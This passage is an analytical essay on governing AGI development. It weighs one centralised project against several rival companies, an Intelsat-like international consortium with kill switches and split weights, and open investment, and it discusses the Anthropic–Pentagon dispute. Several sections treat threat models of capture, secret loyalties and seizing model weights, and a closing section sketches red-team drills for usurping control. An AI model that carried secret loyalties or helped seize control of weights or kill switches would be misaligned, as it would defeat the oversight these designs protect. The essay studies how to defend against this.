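Safeguards also slow legitimate work. If three people each spend ten minutes approving every one of 500 experiments a week, that takes 250 hours, or more than six full-time jobs. A burdensome rule is also easier for a plotter to abolish, because he can truthfully say that it wastes time. Forethought suggests allowing most ambiguous work, logging it and reviewing it later, while requiring more approvals for projects that use a lot of computing power. If only the ten largest experiments need advance approval, the time falls to five hours. Reviewers still have to check the logged work before anybody deploys the resulting model.

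### Anthropic and the Department of War

Forethought considers contracts a particularly promising way to divide power between AI companies and governments, because each side could veto especially dangerous projects or uses. A president who wanted to use a company's AI to spy on his opponents would then need the company's consent. This wouldn't help if the president and the company's chief executive were allies, since neither would object.

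A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense has tested this kind of veto. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. By the company's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 on using Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

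Talks collapsed in early 2026, and in March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Officials normally reserve this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar the rest of the government from using them.

Courts have split over the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that one of them violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended on the company's actions, whatever its reasons. The majority thought the Pentagon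 reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks that the Pentagon considered part of the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat honest, open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

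Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to reconsider, and on November 18 the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remained in force.

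On one reading, Anthropic's refusal is a check on the state. Both uses it refused would let AI replace people who might disobey orders to watch the public or fire weapons. A promise to use Claude only lawfully also depends on who interprets the law. At first, a single Justice Department lawyer did this for the National Security Agency's secret surveillance programme of 2001.

On the other reading, an unelected company is overruling an elected government. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The armed forces also need to know that their software will work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on November 20 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Those restrictions are much broader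 than the two limits in Anthropic's account. Amodei says he accepts that the military must make operational decisions, and he says his exceptions concern only broad areas of use.

Both readings have merit, and much depends on the kind of veto the company has. If the company says in advance which uses it won't support, the government can look for another supplier. A hidden restriction, or the ability to switch the model off during a battle, would give a company's leader the kind of power that Forethought fears. Anthropic stated its two limits openly, and Judge Lin found no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. The appeals court gave more weight to the department's fear that Anthropic could change Claude later.

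Anthropic's veto also blocks very little if other suppliers agree to the government's demands. In a paper abstract posted on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt writes that OpenAI did not visibly resist them, and he attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader rather than to the company's structure. If he is right, the check depends on one person, and a successor could abandon it. The department couldn't change Anthropic's terms on its own, but it could punish the company for keeping them. The designation also makes refusal riskier for the next company, as Anthropic itself argues (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

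It would be better for Congress to write limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Every supplier would then face the same rules, chosen by elected representatives. A supplier's right to refuse would still be worth keeping as a backup, in case a president ignored the law or controlled the Congress that wrote it.

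## One centre or several: comparing centralisation with resilience

A supplier's right to refuse is worth little if the government owns the only supplier. Some plans for AI would create that situation by merging the leading companies' work into one national or international project. The designer of such a project can centralise three things separately, though people usually debate these plans as a single choice for or against centralisation.

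*Authority* is centralised if one node, or a group of nodes with the same superior, can act without anyone else's agreement. *Information* is centralised if all decision-makers rely on the same source. *Physical assets*, such as computers and stored copies of a model, are centralised if someone can control the whole system by seizing one site, or end it by destroying one.

Systems often centralise some of the three and distribute the others. One general, Leslie Groves, ran the Manhattan Project, but its main sites were in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico, and most of its workers knew only their own task. Bybit did the opposite, dividing authority among six signers who all read the same website. A call for "a Manhattan Project for AI" is therefore unclear until its author says which of the three to centralise.

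### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares centralised and decentralised authority by the mistakes people make under each. Honest people sometimes approve bad proposals and reject good ones, and an organisation's structure determines which of these mistakes go uncorrected.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extended the comparison. In a *hierarchy*, a proposal moves up one level at a time, and the organisation adopts it only if every level approves. In a *polyarchy*, the proposal moves from one unit to the next until one approves it, which is enough for adoption. In a *committee*, all n members review the proposal at the same time, and at least k must approve it (a k-of-n rule).

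In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve a proposal. If each of five reviewers independently makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the polyarchy adopts a bad proposal with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

| Structure | Adopts a bad proposal | Rejects a good proposal | Average reviews of a bad proposal | Average reviews of a good proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyarchy | 41% | 0.001% | 4.1 | 1.1 |
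| Committee, three of five | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5 | 5 |
| Hierarchy | 0.001% | 41% | 1.1 | 4.1 |

A hierarchy needs few reviews when most proposals are bad, because the first level usually stops them. But it is slow to adopt good ones. If each review takes a week, a five-level hierarchy needs five weeks to adopt a proposal, whereas a committee whose members review it at the same time needs one.

The best threshold for a committee depends on how common and how harmful bad proposals are. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into one number:

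β = (share of bad proposals × harm from each) / (share of good proposals × benefit from each).

A committee should adopt a proposal if the evidence from its members' votes exceeds β. In this example, a reviewer is nine times as likely to approve a good proposal as a bad one, so each approval multiplies the evidence by nine. Each rejection divides it by nine. Three approvals and two rejections give a factor of 9, four approvals and one rejection give 729, and five approvals give 59,049.

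Suppose a bad release does 1,000 times as much harm as a good one does good. If one proposal in ten is bad, β is about 111, and the committee should require four approvals. If half are bad, β is 1,000, and the committee should require all five. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same models, finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient. This fits the example, because the extreme rules are best only when β is extreme.

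Adding reviewers would reduce both kinds of mistake, but Sah and Stiglitz point out that eliminating mistakes entirely would take infinitely many reviewers. They also assume that reviewers share the same goal and err independently, so their model covers honest mistakes but not capture.

Some of their other work is relevant to capture because it studies managers who choose their successors. Athenarium's *Bureaucratic conniptions* reports that they found the number of good managers varies less in decentralised systems, while centralised systems more easily end up with very many or very few. A single AI project with an excellent head might do better than five ordinary companies, but a bad head could appoint another bad one.

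### The unilateralist's curse

A polyarchy can arise without anybody designing it. If five laboratories each discover the same dangerous technique, any of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that such groups act too often even when every member wants only the common good. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member has probably overestimated the benefits.

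If N agents each have a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

In a polyarchy, where any one agent can approve an action, five agents who each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad one will approve it 41% of the time. In Bostrom and colleagues' main example, each agent's estimate equals the act's true value plus a random error. When the act's harm is as large as the typical error, a single agent goes ahead about 16% of the time, while at least one of four agents does so about half the time.

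One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. Another case is the publication of how the hydrogen bomb worked. Only four governments are thought to have known, and each had kept the secret. In the late 1970s, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

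The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any member can prevent an action, the most pessimistic member decides, so the group does too little, which is the same mistake a hierarchy makes.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- **Sharing evidence** may settle the disagreement, though it is no help when the evidence is itself the dangerous secret.
- **A stricter personal standard** works even without communication. Someone who finds that nobody else has acted should suspect her own estimate. In one version of their model, each of four agents should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error.
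- **Letting one member decide**, even the tallest, removes the bias towards action. In the example with five agents, the risk falls from 41% to 10%.
- **A majority vote** cuts it to 0.86%, provided that the members' errors are independent.

This works only if members accept the result. American microbiologists did in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines.

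Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm over the course of history. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, starts from their concession. Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, stresses that the problem need not affect agents who allow for their own fallibility. That is true, but the problem remains if one of the five laboratories does not make that allowance.

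A sensible rule would treat exposing wrongdoing differently from releasing a dangerous capability, because a mistaken whistleblower usually does limited damage, while a model's weights cannot be made private again once they are published.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason for AI companies to share the decision to release a dangerous system, which they can do without merging. Some people use the curse to argue for a single AI project, and replacing five independent companies with one director would reduce the risk of a wrongful release from 41% to 10%. Keeping the five companies separate and requiring a majority vote on dangerous releases would reduce it to 0.86%.

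### The case for a single project, and the case against

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs three main effects of merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at essentially all economically useful work.

Companies racing each other may neglect safety for fear of losing, and a single Western AI project would have no Western competitor. It could also pool the companies' computers, gain a larger lead over China, and use some of that lead to pause when the technology became most dangerous. However, teams within one project can race too, and China might respond by merging its own efforts. Politicians might also find a pause harder to defend if they had justified the project as a way to beat China. Competition also has benefits, because companies look for flaws in each other's systems and publish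 safety research to appear responsible.

A merger could also make theft harder, because one project has fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But the merged project would be a more attractive target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. Forethought thinks centralising is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

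The third effect, on the concentration of power, is the main argument against merging. Rivals have both the expertise to detect misconduct at another company and a reason to expose it. They also force each company to sell its best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its best model to itself, and it would be closer to the government meant to supervise it. These conditions make exclusive access and secret loyalties more likely, which in turn make a coup easier. The project's founders could build in checks and balances, but Forethought notes that these would depend on policy, which is easier to reverse than competition.

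Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would probably be harmful overall because of this third effect, but it calls the guess very uncertain and says it hasn't modelled the trade-offs. Its members put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks this risk is higher could accept all of Forethought's reasoning about power and still prefer one project, if they also thought merging projects would greatly reduce racing.

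More than one AGI project could survive even if training becomes very expensive, though some supporters of a merger say the expense makes one inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A government could also keep the leader from pulling too far ahead, for example by requiring it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

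Forethought expects the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement to matter more than the number of projects. It also sketches two hybrids. In one, a central project does only the initial training and safety tests, and private companies adapt the models and compete to sell them. In the other, several companies build AI and keep their authority over everything except training a much more capable model, which needs a central body's approval first.

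### An Intelsat for AGI

Foreign governments could also provide the checks that a merger removes. The United States and its allies set up Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members' votes depended on how much they used the system. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its agreement.

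Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so at least one European member had to agree. But if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. The Europeans together could therefore only delay those decisions, though they could veto the rest of the fourteen. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, and a new agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

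Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. The United States would be one of nine founders, alongside Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, the other founders would share 15%, and other investors and countries would have the rest. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting its basic aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

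Under these rules, the United States could block a major decision alone, as could any four of the other founders together. The nine founders would have 67% of the votes, barely enough to pass a major decision without outside support. But the plan lets companies buy non-voting shares. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer and the project counted only countries' votes, the American share of the vote would rise to 52/77, or 68%. The requirement for six founders would then be the only limit on the United States.

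The plan also backs up the votes with physical controls. Half the computing centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the weights and split them so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. If any founder could use a kill switch alone, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so wrongly, the annual risk of a needless shutdown would be 8.6%. That risk is probably worth accepting for protection against one country seizing AGI. Splitting the weights offers less protection once the model is running, because a computing centre normally needs the weights in usable form.

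The timetable is a more serious weakness. Intelsat's allies accepted unfavourable terms at first because the United States had promised to renegotiate, and it did. The AGI treaty would promise permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever comes first. But AGI might give the United States the power to ignore its promise, which satellites never did. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first successful project could become a de facto world government. If that is a realistic danger, the other founders should settle the permanent rules before anyone builds AGI.

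Forethought tentatively favours this consortium, although it leaned against a single Western project in a 2024 note. The two positions are compatible if foreign governments can provide the check on power that is lost when rival projects merge. Those governments would need their own experts inside the project, because a government that relies on American reports when it votes has little more than formal authority.

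### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies. People around the world could buy shares, governments would set the safety rules, and the companies would strengthen their internal governance. The plan would also try to reduce the risk that a state confiscates the companies. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* explains that foreign governments could invest too, and that the plan relies on property rights, which have been tested much more thoroughly than any newly designed institution.

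Owning shares would give people in many countries part of the profits but might give them very little authority, because founders can keep most of the votes, as they do at Anthropic and Meta. A foreign government with 2% of a company could sell its shares in protest but couldn't stop a release, while the host government could stop it. Open investment would therefore leave much of the control with the host country.

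The table compares the designs by who controls the release of a model.

| Design | Who can release | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| One US government project | The project's head, under the president | The president; Congress, by passing a law |
| Intelsat-like consortium | Two-thirds of votes, including six of nine founders | The United States; any four other founders; countries with more than a third of votes |
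| Open investment in one company | Management, within the host government's rules | The host government; a majority of the board |
| Open investment in several companies | Any company, within the same rules | The host government for all of them; each board for its own company |

In the last row the unilateralist's curse returns, unless the host government requires the companies to decide on dangerous releases together.

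### Comparing designs with invented numbers

A table like this shows who holds which power, but it can't show which design is safest. For that, an analyst also needs estimates, and she can proceed as follows:

1. List the failures that matter, including paralysis.
2. Estimate the chance of each failure under each design over the same period.
3. Add the cost of delay, in the same units.
4. Find the *break-even value* of the most disputed estimate, where two designs come out equal.
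5. Change the other estimates one at a time to see how far the break-even value moves.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Over ten years, a single project has an unknown chance c of capture, a 3% chance of theft and a 2% chance of an accident caused by racing. With three projects, rivals expose most plots, so the chance of capture falls to 0.3c. Each project has its own 3% chance of theft, so the chance of at least one theft rises to 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%. The chance of an accident caused by racing rises to 5%.

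- One project: c + 3% + 2% = c + 5%
- Three projects: 0.3c + 8.7% + 5% = 0.3c + 13.7%

The two are equal when 0.7c is 8.7%, so c is about 12.4%. Below that, one project is safer. The analyst only needs to know whether c is above or below 12.4%.

Delay can count for or against a single project. Suppose bureaucracy would make the single project deliver new medicines a year later, and the analyst considers that as bad as one extra percentage point of risk. The project's total then becomes c + 6%. If the extra year would instead allow better safety tests, she should lower her estimate of the accident risk.

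| Change to the example | Break-even value of c |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Delay adds one point to the single project's total | 11.0% |
| Regulation cuts the three projects' racing risk from 5% to 3% | 9.6% |
| A single project attracts better thieves, so its theft risk is 6% | 8.1% |
| Three projects only halve the chance of capture | 17.4% |
| Capture is five times as bad as theft or an accident | 2.5% |

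The biggest problem with simply adding the risks, as the last row shows, is that the sum treats all three failures as equally bad. A stolen model might do limited harm, while a dictatorship armed with AI could last for generations.

Adding the risks also counts a decade with both a theft and an accident as two failures, but that makes little difference here. If the failures are independent and the analyst calculates the chance of at least one, the break-even value is 12.1%. It matters more that one failure can cause another. For example, a theft by China could start a new race. If three projects use the same security software, one attack might also steal the weights of all three. The total chance of a theft would then be lower than 8.7%, but each successful attack would be worse.

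Finally, the sum leaves out how much good each design would do and who would benefit. Three companies competing for customers might make AI much cheaper, which could justify some extra risk.

### Expected loss and minimax regret

If the analyst can attach probabilities to different values of c, she can choose the design with the lowest *expected loss*, the average loss weighted by those probabilities. Without probabilities, she can use *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A design's regret at a given value of c is how much more it loses than the best design would have lost. She finds each design's largest possible regret, then picks the design with the smallest one.

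Suppose she thinks that c is either 2% or 30%.

| Design | Total risk if c is 2% | Total risk if c is 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 7.0% | 35.0% | 12.3 points |
| Three projects | 14.3% | 22.7% | 7.3 points |

Under minimax regret, she would choose three projects. But if she thinks there is an 80% chance that c is 2%, the expected loss is 12.6% for one project and 16.0% for three, so she would choose one project to minimise expected loss. The methods give different answers because minimax regret doesn't account for how unlikely the bad case is.

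Minimax regret is attractive when nobody has a good basis for estimating the probabilities, but its recommendation depends heavily on which extreme cases the analyst includes. Lowering the top value of c from 30% to 20% reduces the largest regret for one project to 5.3 points and reverses the recommendation. Someone who wants three projects can therefore get that result by including a sufficiently extreme tyranny scenario.

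It is more useful as a way to look for compromises. Suppose a hybrid, with one central project for initial training and several companies selling the results, has a total risk of 0.5c + 8%. Its risk is 9% if c is 2% and 23% if c is 30%, so its largest regret is two percentage points. Its expected loss of 11.8% is also the lowest of the three options. These figures favour the hybrid because they assume its limits work. Forethought asks what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. If nothing would, the hybrid's risk is c + 8%, which is always higher than the risk of an ordinary single project.

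### Trying to break the design

Exercises can show whether such limits work before anyone relies on them. In a *tabletop exercise*, the real officials talk through a crisis. This is cheap and often reveals that two people each expected the other to act. In a *live drill*, they use the real equipment. In a *red-team exercise*, a group plays the adversary and tries to win.

For the nine-country consortium, a useful set might be:

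- **Absence:** without warning, the organisers cut off four founders for a day, then see whether the others can still stop a malfunctioning model.
- **Usurpation:** a team playing the project's director tries to obtain usable weights without six founders' consent.
- **Seizure:** American staff pretend to take over a computing centre while other founders try to use the kill switch.
- **Deadlock:** four founders refuse every proposal for a week, and the organisers record which decisions could not wait.

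The red team has to be free to win. In 2002 the American armed forces held a $250 million war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired general playing the enemy, sent orders by motorcycle so that nobody could intercept them, and sank 16 ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. An outside body should therefore write the rules of the consortium's exercises and publish the main results, even if it withholds details that would help a real attacker.

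Exercises are better at finding faults than at proving that a system is safe. A kill switch that fails one time in ten would still pass 30 drills in a row about 4% of the time. Real plotters can also choose when to act, and a leader who behaves well in an exercise gives up nothing by doing so. Exercises are therefore more informative about theft and paralysis than about c.

### Do the numbers give false precision?

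Nobody knows the chance that someone will capture an AI project, so a figure like 12.4% can make a guess look scientific. Officials may repeat the figure without its assumptions, and a government that wants a single project can simply set c at 5%. The calculation may also leave out harms that are hard to measure, such as people having less say over their future.

But anyone who chooses a single project has decided, at least implicitly, that the extra risk of capture is worth accepting, even if they refuse to use numbers. The calculation lets others see and dispute that judgement. If one adviser puts c at 5% and another at 20%, they can stop arguing about theft and focus on what would prevent capture.

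The analyst can reduce the danger by using ranges, rounding the results and asking several people for estimates before they know which answer each estimate supports. At least some of those people should gain nothing from either design. She should also report when the estimates are too uncertain to show which design is safer. In the example, if c could plausibly be anything from 5% to 20%, either design might be safer. Money is then better spent on measures that help in both cases, and Forethought recommends two: better protection against theft, and reliable ways to prevent secret loyalties.
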